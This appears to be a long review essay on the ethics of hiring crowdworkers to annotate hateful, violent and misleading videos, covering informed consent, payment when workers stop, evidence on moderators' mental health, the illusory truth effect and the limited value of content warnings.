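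The variation arises partly because the boards use different tests. Kaushik and colleagues compare the guidance of two American institutions. Whittier College advises that interviews about things, products or policies may not count as research on human subjects, and gives the example of asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University counts any project as such research if it both interacts with participants, for example through surveys or assessments, and publishes the data. An annotator who judges a sermon would probably not be a subject at Whittier but might well be one at Loyola.

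In these cases, whether annotators count as human subjects does not depend on how risky their work is. Kaushik and colleagues class people as clear subjects when researchers randomly assign them to different ways of writing reading-comprehension questions, a low-risk task. By the same reasoning, people who watch sectarian propaganda for hours are not subjects if the researcher only wants the labels. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?* (2021) tested ways of collecting data from crowdworkers, and New York University's board told the researchers that even such experiments were exempt from its oversight. This need not contradict Kaushik and colleagues, because exempt research can still involve human subjects, but it shows that the label "human subject" may change little in practice.

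Three video studies from different countries and years cannot show how ethics boards decide in general. The boards may also have had reasons that the researchers did not report. For example, Jo and Wojcieszak asked their crowdworkers about sexual orientation, disability and politics, and those questions alone could have made the workers research subjects.

The regulation considers risk only after a board has decided that someone is a subject. A study can get a faster review if it poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine tests. Shmueli and colleagues think disturbing content may exceed this limit. People see offensive videos in daily life, but rarely in the concentration that labellers do. In *MetaHarm*, at least two of the three groups of labellers judged 72% of the videos harmful, which would be about 18 in a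 batch of 25, although that figure includes clickbait and gambling as well as violence.

The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand is also a poor fit for hateful videos. Under the regulation, an intervention is benign only if the researcher has no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. That is hard to claim about videos chosen because they might be hateful. A board could instead treat the labelling as a survey, since the survey exemption has no such condition.

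Ethics review also did not guarantee better terms for annotators. Albadi and colleagues needed no approval, yet they warned their workers and let them quit at any time with pay. Workers in the YouTube audit could also quit at any time and still be paid. Jo and Wojcieszak had approval, but their consent text did not promise crowdworkers payment for unfinished tasks. They regularly checked on the students' emotional state and workload but describe no similar care for the 544 crowdworkers. Each crowdworker saw fewer videos than the students did, but they came from outside the university and had nobody there to turn to.

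### What consent should contain

Annotators' formal status is a poor guide, so requesters should ask for informed consent whenever the videos may distress people, whether or not an ethics board requires it. This adds little work, because most of what annotators need to know belongs in a good job description anyway. The consent text from *MetaHarm* is a useful test case because Jo and Wojcieszak published it in full.

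| What annotators need to know | What Jo and Wojcieszak told crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Kinds of content | "Harmful" videos, with no mention of self-harm, sexual abuse or violence |
| Amount | Five test videos, then 25 more, taking 5 to 20 minutes |
| Purpose | To identify harmful videos on YouTube |
| Data kept about them | They would fill in "a short questionnaire" |
| Right to stop | At any time, without giving a reason and without penalty |
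| Pay if they stop | Nothing about unfinished work, and no pay for anyone who failed the test |

The consent text warned people that they might feel targeted or hurt, and that the videos might bring back bad experiences. But they could not judge how likely this was without knowing what kinds of video to expect. Jo and Wojcieszak's search terms included "dead body" and "hanging dog", which few people would guess from the word "harmful". The consent text should name each kind of content, because someone who can watch many flat-Earth videos may be unable to watch one about self-harm.

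The number of videos matters because a person may cope with two hateful videos but not twenty. Jo and Wojcieszak stated the number clearly, and their time estimate was roughly right, since the median worker needed 18.37 minutes. For longer projects, annotators also need to know how many batches they can take and over how many days.

Annotators should also know what the researcher will do with their answers. Someone who agrees to help identify hateful videos has not agreed to a study of how Muslims or conservatives judge those videos. If the researcher may compare annotators, or release each annotator's answers so that others can, the consent text should include this. This would also give annotators some say in the two-stage research that Kaushik and colleagues worry about, even if no ethics board reviews it.

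Consent texts should also be specific about personal data. A "short questionnaire" could mean age and gender, and workers could not tell from the consent text that it would ask about their sexuality and disabilities. Requesters should tell workers what they will be asked, whether they can skip questions, who will see the answers and how long the researcher will keep them. They should also mention the worker ID and time records, which they receive without asking.

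When research needs full consent, the Common Rule already requires most of this, including the purpose, the expected duration, the foreseeable risks and the right to withdraw. It is less clear about payment. People who withdraw must not lose benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled", but the requester can still decide that they are entitled to nothing for an unfinished task.

That makes pay on stopping the easiest element to overlook, but it determines how freely workers can stop. Jo and Wojcieszak paid $2 for 25 videos, or 8 cents each. A worker who stopped after 20 would have earned $1.60 at that rate, but the consent text didn't guarantee her any of it. Workers who took the test had to watch five possibly harmful videos, and those who classified more than one wrongly were paid nothing. About 6% failed. Requesters can easily avoid this unpaid exposure by paying for the test or using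 harmless videos in it.

### Can people who need the money refuse?

Workers may not be consenting freely even when the consent text is complete. Some crowdworkers depend on the income, and a person who needs to buy food this week can't easily refuse a task that contains racist videos. The Common Rule lists economically disadvantaged people among the groups who need additional safeguards, and Shmueli and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk draws many workers from poorer countries such as India and Bangladesh. Albadi and colleagues hired annotators who lived mainly in Egypt and Algeria.

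Workers may also worry about their approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters have accepted. The audit admitted only workers with a rate of at least 99%, and Jo and Wojcieszak required more than 95%. A worker with exactly 1,000 accepted tasks falls below 99% at her eleventh rejection. Returning an unfinished task on Mechanical Turk normally neither counts as a rejection nor earns any pay. If she hurries through the videos instead, a rejection could disqualify her from other requesters' tasks for months.

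It would be paternalistic for researchers to withhold such work from anyone who badly needs the money, as some people conclude they should. Doing so would take an option away from people who have few, on the assumption that they cannot judge their own interests, and would leave them just as poor. It would also harm research on hate, because the people who best understand an insult in Egyptian Arabic often live in Egypt. Besides, not all crowdworkers are desperately poor. In *MetaHarm*, 80% said they worked full time and nearly three quarters had a bachelor's degree, although these figures do not show how much they relied on the extra income.

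The paternalism objection is convincing against a ban, but it does not justify every condition that a needy person would accept. Poverty makes it hard to refuse work, and a researcher with a small labelling budget cannot change that. But the researcher decides whether a worker who stops halfway also loses the money she has already earned or gets a rejection on her record. These added penalties undermine consent most clearly, and the researcher can remove them without excluding anyone. On Mechanical Turk, for example, the researcher could add a button for submitting an unfinished batch, and promise to accept the batch and pay for the videos already labelled.

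Paying for completed work still puts some pressure on workers to continue, because those who stop give up the rest of the fee. Paying the whole fee to everyone who stops would remove that pressure but also reward people for leaving after the first video. Smaller batches are a reasonable compromise. Albadi and colleagues paid 35 cents for each page of five videos, so even a worker left unpaid for an unfinished page would have lost less than 35 cents by stopping.

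Students who label videos for a professor may feel pressured by concern about a grade or a reference as well as by money. Paying them for unfinished work does not address that concern. It would help if someone with no influence over their studies recruited them and did not tell the professor who declined.

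## What does watching harmful videos do to annotators?

Requesters need to know the risks of a task to describe them honestly. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from content moderators, who decide whether a platform should remove a post. Like annotators, they view harmful material and sort it into categories, but they do it for hours a day as a job. Even for moderators, Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, found only a few very recent studies that set out to measure or improve wellbeing, and little agreement on what such studies should measure.

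### When viewing counts as trauma

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, negative emotions such as fear or guilt, and constant alertness. A diagnosis under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual, also requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence.

This usually means that the event happened to them or in front of them. But the manual also accepts "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of such events, as when police officers keep hearing the details of child abuse. Exposure through screens or pictures counts under this heading only if it is part of the person's work, so someone paid to label execution videos might qualify.

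Many of the videos in research on offensive and misleading content show no death, injury or sexual violence, so a clinician could not diagnose an annotator with PTSD from watching them. Examples are a speech that insults immigrants and a clip that recommends garlic against COVID-19. An annotator could still become anxious or depressed after hours of such speeches.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali et al., 2025) explains the harm from viewing as learned fear. People come to fear things by watching others suffer from them, just as they might avoid a junction after seeing a crash there on television. Fear learned this way is generally less likely than direct danger to lead to lasting illness. The paper cites an estimate that 4% of people who go through potentially traumatic events of any kind develop PTSD. Moderators can develop it too, and *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*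 (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas et al., 2024) describes one such patient in Barcelona.

### How many moderators have symptoms?

Gauthier and colleagues studied two groups of moderators. Microsoft funded the research, but they say it had no role in the design or analysis. The first group was 166 people who worked for international contractors, and the recruitment emails targeted India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content, and about two thirds had reviewed images or accounts of child abuse. They filled in standard clinical questionnaires, on which a score above a cut-off indicates a probable disorder.

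The second group consisted of 45 people in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators. The other 26 labelled data or did technical support, and did not expect to see distressing content. All 45 filled in the questionnaires and had a diagnostic interview with a trained clinical interviewer, which is more reliable than a questionnaire.

| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
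|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, interview | No interviews | 1 person | Nobody |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | No interviews | 3 people | Nobody |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

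The figure of about 26% with probable PTSD should be interpreted cautiously, because five of the US moderators screened positive on the questionnaire but interviewers diagnosed only one. The questionnaire also covers trauma from outside work. About two thirds of the comparison group reported a qualifying trauma, although only one of them had seen anything at work that could qualify. The two US groups did not differ significantly on the PTSD or depression questionnaires.

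The two groups did differ in the interviews. PTSD severity averaged 5.61, against 0.04 in the comparison group, on a scale that runs to 80. That gap is d = 1.50, or one and a half standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions. But the interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma, and they counted just one such person in the comparison group. Nearly everyone else there scored zero almost automatically, so the d value exaggerates the difference in suffering.

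The evidence on depression is more worrying. Eleven of the 19 US moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with seven of the 26 others. Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio is based on three moderators and none of the others. Three months later the groups no longer differed on depression, although the moderators still had higher PTSD severity.

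The study also cannot show that the job caused the symptoms. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started, and people with a history of depression may be more likely to take or keep this kind of work. The moderators also chose whether to take part. Those who were struggling may have been keener to answer a survey about mental health, but the worst affected may already have quit, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Almost a third of the comparison group had probable depression without watching any disturbing videos, which suggests that viewing explains only part of the moderators' 42% rate.

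### Does more exposure mean more distress?

Gauthier and colleagues found that the hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression in either group, although people who view more should be worse off if viewing causes the harm. However, most moderators spent about four hours or less, possibly because employers limit it, and an effect is hard to detect when exposure varies so little.

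Other factors predicted symptoms better. The strongest was a habit of negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", but these are so close to symptoms of depression that the questionnaires were probably measuring much the same thing twice. Stress in daily life also predicted symptoms, as did avoidant coping, which means dealing with distress through denial, drink or giving up. Moderators who thought their workplace took wellbeing seriously were less depressed, but their PTSD was no less severe.

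None of the workplace measures in Gauthier and colleagues' study predicted symptoms three months later, so their conclusion that the findings "strongly implicate organizational context" is too strong. Negative thoughts and avoidant coping did predict later symptoms, but the models did not adjust for how ill people were at the start. People who are already depressed tend to have negative thoughts and to be depressed three months later, so the thoughts need not have caused the later symptoms.

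Two British surveys found a link between exposure to harmful content and distress. For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators through social media and professional networks. Of the 167 who finished the survey, 34.6% had moderate to severe psychological distress on a ten-question scale. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored worse than those who saw it less than once a month.

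This difference was no longer significant once the analysis included whether moderators had supportive colleagues, received feedback on the value of their work and felt bad about taking breaks. Spence and colleagues infer that a good workplace protects moderators from being harmed by the content. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the moderators with the most distressing queues had worse employers. The researchers acknowledge that feeling bad about breaks could also be a result of distress.

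An open online survey may attract people with a grievance, so Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the study at a single company in the entertainment industry. About 80% of its moderators answered, so self-selection could skew the results much less. The share with moderate to severe distress was lower, at 24.4%, although these moderators were also younger and mostly based in Asia. An earlier study that Spence and DeMarco cite put the share among students at 17.2%.

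The most useful result for anyone planning a labelling task is that distress was noticeably higher only among moderators who saw distressing content every day. Their distress scores were about 4.5 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 40, than those of moderators who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw it less often or never.

Both surveys questioned moderators only once and relied on them to report their own exposure. A distressed person may find more of the day's videos distressing, so distress could be affecting the reported exposure rather than resulting from it. Researchers would have to follow new recruits from their first day to settle this. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but they were taking part in a resilience programme, so the results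 can't show how the job would have affected them without it.

### From a moderator's job to a batch of 25 videos

A crowdworker who labels one batch of videos watches far less than a moderator does. The typical crowdworker for *MetaHarm* labelled 25 YouTube videos in about 18 minutes, while the international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study spent ten times as long on distressing content every day. Most of the content is also milder. YouTube has usually removed the worst videos before researchers search for them, and a false claim about 5G masts is unlikely to traumatise anyone. It is therefore implausible that a quarter of such crowdworkers would develop PTSD, and quoting the moderators' figures in a consent text would frighten people needlessly.

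A single video can upset someone badly, particularly if it recalls something from their own life. The DSM-5 wording allows for a single "extreme" exposure as well as repeated ones. A batch of 25 videos found through searches like "dead body" could include an extreme one, even if the other 24 were clickbait.

The larger uncertainty is how many batches a person does. A worker may finish one requester's 18-minute task and then do hate speech tasks for two other requesters. Someone who does this most days has the kind of daily exposure that was associated with distress in the Spence surveys. Requesters wouldn't know, because each sees only their own tasks, but they could ask workers how much of this work they have done in the past week and suggest that those who have done a lot skip the task.

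Crowdworkers also lack some of the support that seems to help moderators. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, another survey from Spence's team, most moderators coped by turning to colleagues, and those who did were less distressed. Gauthier and colleagues similarly found that international moderators who had talked about their job with more people had fewer symptoms. Crowdworkers usually work alone and may never talk to anyone else on the task. Low pay may also add to the everyday stress that predicted symptoms among moderators.

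Professional help is also scarce. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content. They note that psychological support exists mainly in companies and formal institutions, and rarely reaches crowdworkers or one-off annotators. The designers often had to infer harm from indirect signals after a task had ended. Even people with steadier data work may lack good health insurance. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that only 23% had health insurance through their employer. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a review of mental health in this kind of work, describes a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist.

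It's unclear how much formal support would help. Neither Spence survey found significantly less distress among moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services, although Spence and DeMarco found that these moderators had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma. People in distress are more likely to seek help, which could hide a real benefit of the services. For a short labelling task, being able to contact another person who knows the material may help annotators more than a link to a counselling service, and it costs the requester little.

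Unlike most moderators, crowdworkers can leave a task. This protects them only if they can afford to leave. It also complicates the evidence, because the people who complete a task and answer questions about it are the ones who could bear the videos.

### What annotators themselves report

Very few studies have directly measured the effects on annotators. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, noted that earlier research on hate speech datasets had largely ignored the health risks to annotators from sustained exposure. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), which describes a dataset of anti-Muslim WhatsApp messages from India, reports no study of how labelling such messages affects people, though the researchers told their annotators to take regular breaks and met them regularly to check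 on their mental health.

Three years later, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, still found no research on annotators' wellbeing. They wanted to interview annotators but ran out of time to get ethics approval. They nonetheless conclude that labelling hate speech harms people's mental and physical health. Their evidence is a literature review that draws heavily on moderators and the helping professions, so it gives little more than a reason to suspect that annotators are harmed too.

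The most direct figures come from two studies of text that Al Emadi and Zaghouani do not mention. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) asked people rating toxic text whether the work affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without negative language. They asked this after the first 100 items and then about every two and three quarter hours. Based on each person's worst answer, 30.2% said the work affected them "much more", 32.1% said "a bit more", 26.4% noticed no difference, and 11.3% were affected less.

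So over 60% felt worse at some point than they would have on an ordinary labelling task. The question only asks for a comparison, so the figure doesn't show how many became ill. Counting each person's worst answer also pushes the figure up, because people who worked for longer had more chances to report a bad day. It is still the best available evidence that this material affects paid annotators as well as moderators.

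Glaese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, ran a similar survey among people who tested and rated an AI chatbot, and a smaller share reported harm. The researchers suggest that mixing harmful with harmless material and letting people skip tasks may have helped, but they did not test this. Skipping offered limited protection because raters read a conversation before deciding whether to rate it. Two mentioned skipping one about sex because it had made them uncomfortable.

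Some workers avoid tasks with offensive content or answer them untruthfully. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, 23.7% named offensive content as a reason for not completing a task, and 20.4% admitted to having answered questions about offensive content untruthfully. The survey did not measure distress, but requesters have a self-interested reason to care about it, because a worker who wants to stop watching a video may choose whichever label ends it soonest.

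None of these figures comes from people who label videos. Video adds faces, screams and movement, and is harder to skim, so its effects could well be stronger. Requesters could easily check this by adding Welbl and colleagues' question and a comment box to the end of each batch, and publishing the answers with the dataset. Researchers would learn more about one-off labelling from a few dozen such surveys than from another study of moderators.

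### False videos and belief

The main risk of misleading videos is that annotators come to believe them. People tend to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar claims are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Former moderators have told journalists that their work led them to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust, but such accounts can't show how common this is or whether repetition was the cause.

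Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether repetition makes headlines seem more true to moderators. They studied 199 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs several of the authors. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was similar for true and false headlines, so professional experience did not make the moderators immune to the effect.

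In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. This removed the effect for false headlines. Large samples of the general public in India and the Philippines gave similar results. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend getting moderators to think about accuracy from the start.

A much larger body of research supports this advice, with some qualifications. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a claim raised belief in it by 0.37 standard deviations on average, after correcting for publication bias. The effect was only 0.10 when people judged the claim's truth at first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they did an irrelevant task. But this protection seems to fade after about two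 days, and most annotators remember a job for longer than that.

Jung and colleagues gave the workers in their YouTube audit examples and a list of debunked claims. This should help, mainly because workers deciding whether a video is "supporting misinformation" can easily judge what the speaker is promoting instead of whether it is true. A worker can correctly note that a video recommends sesame oil against COVID-19 without considering whether sesame oil works. If the list includes that claim, the worker can see that it has been debunked.

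The meta-analysis also suggests that specific corrections work better than general ones. When researchers gave people a cue that a particular statement was false, the effect reversed, and people believed the repeated statement slightly less than a new one. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. The audit's list is closer to a specific cue, if workers connect its entries with the claims in the videos. Examples probably do less to correct false beliefs, since they mainly show workers how to apply the labels.

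A list of fact-checked claims also has gaps. YouTube videos often contain several claims, and a worker who recognises the one about Bill Gates may still come to believe another about vaccines that no fact-checker has listed. The risk is greatest for claims that sound plausible. Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, so few workers will come to believe the 5G theory. But "local concoctions", one of the audit's search terms, could lead them to reasonable-sounding remedies that they might try.

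The audit's topics also overlap, so a worker who labels many videos may hear the same claim from ten speakers. Most experiments repeat claims far fewer times, and mostly use written or spoken statements rather than persuasive videos with a doctor in a white coat. The effect on such a worker may therefore be larger than the few percentage points Lin and colleagues found.

A correction after the task would be a sensible addition. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, feedback at the end of the first exposure reversed the effect more strongly than almost any other cue, although only seven results support this. A requester could end each batch with a short page that lists the false claims the worker saw and explains what is wrong with each. This is easier if the requester groups videos by topic.

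### Annotators who belong to the group attacked

Hateful videos pose a further risk to annotators who belong to the group under attack. A Muslim annotator who watches a call to drive Muslims out of a town is hearing a threat against herself, and that threat remains after she finishes the task. If she has met the same abuse in the street, the video may also bring back memories of it. Gonzalez and Matias report that researchers have linked work with hate speech in general to intrusive thoughts and constant alertness.

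There is hardly any evidence on whether annotators suffer more when a video attacks a group they belong to. More than three quarters of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey had seen hate speech, but the published analysis does not compare members of targeted groups with other moderators. PTSD questionnaires would be a poor way to measure this, because most hate speech falls outside the DSM-5 definition of trauma. A better study would show members of several groups the same videos and ask about distress straight afterwards and again a week later.

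In the meantime, some researchers take precautions. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) studied how raters' identities affect their judgements of toxic comments. To limit how much abuse raters saw about their own identities, the researchers scored the comments with software beforehand and drew only 30% of the sample from those scored as likely to be toxic. This was a reasonable guess at a safe level, but they did not test whether it reduced distress, and toxicity-scoring software will miss some insults that only members of the targeted group recognise.

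It would be a mistake to exclude people from labelling videos that attack their own group, even though doing so would be simpler. They often understand coded insults that others miss, and if only non-Muslims labelled a dataset of anti-Muslim videos, the people with most at stake would have no say in what counts as hate. Many may want to do the work for that reason. But if researchers seek out Muslim annotators because their labels are better, they are asking people the abuse already hurts to watch more of it. Researchers should tell annotators beforehand which groups the videos attack, let them choose a batch about something else for the same pay, and never assign anyone videos about their own group without asking.

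## Do content warnings protect annotators?

Telling annotators beforehand which groups a video attacks lets those who would rather not watch it pick another task and avoid the harm completely. Many requesters also hope that a content warning will soften the effect on people who stay, but someone who reads "racist videos" and carries on may end up as upset as if she had read nothing.

### What experiments on warnings have found

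Psychologists often call content warnings "trigger warnings" and have mostly tested them on readings, images and films. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled the results of 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. According to The Mental Elf's review of their paper, *Trigger warnings*, most of the studies warned about half of their participants, chosen at random, and measured reactions immediately, in a single session.

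| Outcome | Number of studies | Effect of a warning, in standard deviations | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after viewing | 9 | 0.02 | -0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anxiety before viewing | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | -0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding of a text | 3 | 0.06 | -0.02 to 0.14 |

The effect sizes come from Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, which summarises the 2022 preprint, so the published figures may differ slightly. The study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, which reports on the published version.

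Warnings made almost no difference to distress after viewing, and the interval was narrow, so any benefit the studies missed is probably small. Warnings also made people more anxious beforehand, and Bridgland told the Association for Psychological Science that this anxiety didn't seem to help them brace themselves.

The three researchers point out in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that 142 of the 144 results came from samples that included trauma survivors, the group warnings are said to be meant for. The result also holds for video. *Trigger warnings are trivially helpful at reducing negative affect* reports six experiments with stories and videos. In one, some people read that the next video might show graphic footage of a fatal car crash, and others got no warning. Both groups reported similar distress and similar numbers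 of intrusive thoughts.

The findings on avoidance are harder to interpret. In the experiments, people who saw a warning viewed the material about as often as people who did not, and sometimes a warning attracted them. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* describes a study in which people choosing between articles preferred the ones with warnings. Yet people expect warnings to put them off. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would make them avoid the material, and 71% thought it would make others avoid it.

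The average could be near zero even if some people used the warning to leave, provided others came in out of curiosity. In a later study, Bridgland and two colleagues asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for a week, noting each warning they saw on social media and whether they looked anyway. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025).

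*Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that about 11% of those who saw warnings always avoided the content, and more than a third always looked. The 90% therefore seems to include everyone who looked even once. Only about half the participants saw a warning, so the 11% amounts to roughly 14 people. Some of them were uninterested, but others wanted to avoid particular things, such as cruelty to animals, and the warnings let them do so.

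More troublingly, people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress were no more likely to look away than anyone else. A requester can't assume that the people a video would hurt most will read the warning and leave.

### Vague and detailed wording

Bridgland and her co-authors doubted that better wording would help, because vague and specific warnings had produced similar results. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in *Cognition and Emotion* that gives a reason to reconsider. Hannah Willems and her colleagues showed 143 adults a 12-minute film with physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety or intrusive memories. Another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third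 saw an age restriction.

The three groups were equally anxious before and after the film. But over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning recorded significantly more intrusive memories than those who had read the detailed one. They were also less confident they could cope with such memories. The group with only an age restriction had no such increase, so the vague warning may have been worse than none. Willems and her colleagues suggest that it made people watch for a threat without telling them what it was.

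This need not contradict the meta-analysis, because most of the earlier studies stopped measuring at the end of the session and would have missed memories that came back two days later. However, the groups had fewer than 50 people each, and their overall distress didn't differ. In a conference abstract, *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) write that warnings are "most beneficial" when they specify the content and the likely reactions. As Setionago describes the results, the detailed warning did better than the vague one, but there is no sign that it beat the age restriction. The detailed warning is still the better choice for requesters, who have to warn people anyway so that they can decline.

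People in all three groups felt respected, including those who got only an age restriction. The result therefore can't show that people appreciate warnings, although Setionago takes it as a sign that they do.

A warning may reduce distress if it also includes advice on how to manage emotions. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), researchers trained people in distraction (thinking about something else) and reappraisal (changing how one thinks about what one sees), then showed them upsetting photographs, each behind a blurred screen with a warning. People reported less distress when the screen included a reminder to use either technique than when it gave no instruction.

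Annotators can't use distraction, because someone thinking about her holiday can't label a video properly. Reappraisal suits the work better. An annotator could remind herself, for example, that she is examining propaganda and doesn't have to answer it. But a second experiment, which compared separate groups of people, tested only distraction. The evidence for reappraisal therefore comes from trained volunteers looking at still images, and nobody knows whether one sentence of advice would help an untrained person through 25 videos.

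### Why annotators may react differently

Most of the people in these studies were students or internet users deciding what to look at. Some were crowdworkers. Bellet, Jones and McNally (2018) recruited 270 people on Mechanical Turk for one of the first experiments, but asked them to read literary passages rather than label anything.

Unlike a social media user who scrolls past a warning, a crowdworker who declines a task loses the fee, so some workers will accept videos that they would avoid in their free time. But curiosity, the main reason people gave for looking in the diary study, probably matters less to someone who is scanning a list of paid tasks for the best rate. A crowdworker who reads "racist videos" may take the next task on the list instead. The avoidance figures could therefore be too high or too low for annotators.

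Laboratory studies may also underestimate how many people would leave. Volunteers usually learn from the consent form that an experiment includes upsetting material, so those who most want to avoid it may never take part. Bridgland told Dolan that taking part in a laboratory study is inherently coercive, which was one reason for doing the diary study.

An experiment also shows participants only one film or a few images, while an annotator may label one batch after another for weeks. The Mental Elf notes that little is known about repeated exposure to distressing content or to the warnings themselves. If every warning makes people slightly more anxious, a notice before each of 25 videos could do more harm than one at the start. The studies in the meta-analysis came from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, while many crowdworkers live elsewhere.

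None of these differences suggests that warnings would reduce the videos' effect on annotators when they don't do so for other people. Requesters should treat a warning as part of consent, but it can't replace measures that protect the annotators who continue.

### What workers and requesters want

Workers mainly want warnings that help them decide whether to accept a task. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) studied risk disclosure, which means telling workers before they accept a task what harmful material it contains and how it may affect them. They held separate one-hour sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 requesters and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms. They asked each person to describe an ideal system and then criticise mock-ups, which ranged from a general "sensitive content" notice to examples with a severity rating.

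Many of the workers wanted to know what the images in a task show. One had been upset by a task that the requester had not marked as sensitive. Another abandoned a task that she found too "brutal", and a third finished one that distressed him because he felt he had no option. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, social media users similarly said that warnings let them decide whether to look, but only if the warnings specify self-harm.

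Even a detailed warning depends on workers knowing what they can't bear. One worker didn't realise that she never wanted to see people getting injured until a task showed her a violent fight. However good the warning is, workers like her need to be able to leave a task after starting it.

Several requesters feared that detailed warnings would drive workers away. One expected most workers to switch on any filter that hid sensitive tasks, leaving too few people for a study. Another replied that a requester must describe the task accurately before worrying about how many people take part. Workers' views were more mixed than the first requester expected. Some preferred to decide task by task because a filter would leave them with less work, while one said that his mental health mattered more than having fewer tasks.

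The platform employees saw some role for platforms in protecting workers. One admitted that asking workers to opt in gives a company "some cover", but thought platforms should also offer someone to contact. Another suggested telling workers the odds of seeing something harmful. The third said their platform was exploring filters by topic but couldn't yet classify tasks reliably. Qian and colleagues conclude that platforms try to balance protecting workers against not intervening and keeping people taking part. The study included only three employees from two platforms, so it can't show what the industry as a whole wants.

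The study also can't show whether detailed warnings drive away many workers, because it collected opinions and did not test real tasks. The 11 workers had all stayed in this kind of work, and people who had left might have asked for more. A requester could cheaply test the effect of detailed warnings by posting the same task once with a vague warning and once with a detailed one, then comparing how many people accept it, how many finish and how accurate their labels are.

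### How requesters decide what to disclose

In interviews for *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues also asked requesters how they warn workers. Some thought an honest task description was enough. One relied partly on keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups", and another warned that the material might be sensitive or controversial. A few named the content or its possible effects, including "fear and depression". One requester assumed crowdworkers were used to such material because they spend time on the internet.

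Researchers did not always add content warnings out of concern for workers. One did so in case somebody complained. Others changed their practice only after workers wrote to them, and one learned from such a message that a worker blamed the task for his PTSD.

Some requesters kept their warnings vague to avoid skewing the data. If workers read that a task is about bias, they may look for bias and find more of it. This is a serious concern in an experiment on people's spontaneous reactions. It matters much less in a labelling task, where the requester gains little by leaving "hateful" out of the warning because the instructions already list it as a possible answer.

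A vague warning can also damage the data. One requester noticed more short, vague answers when he had not warned people properly. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the survey in which a fifth of Mechanical Turk workers admitted to answering questions about offensive content untruthfully.

### What Prolific and Mechanical Turk offer

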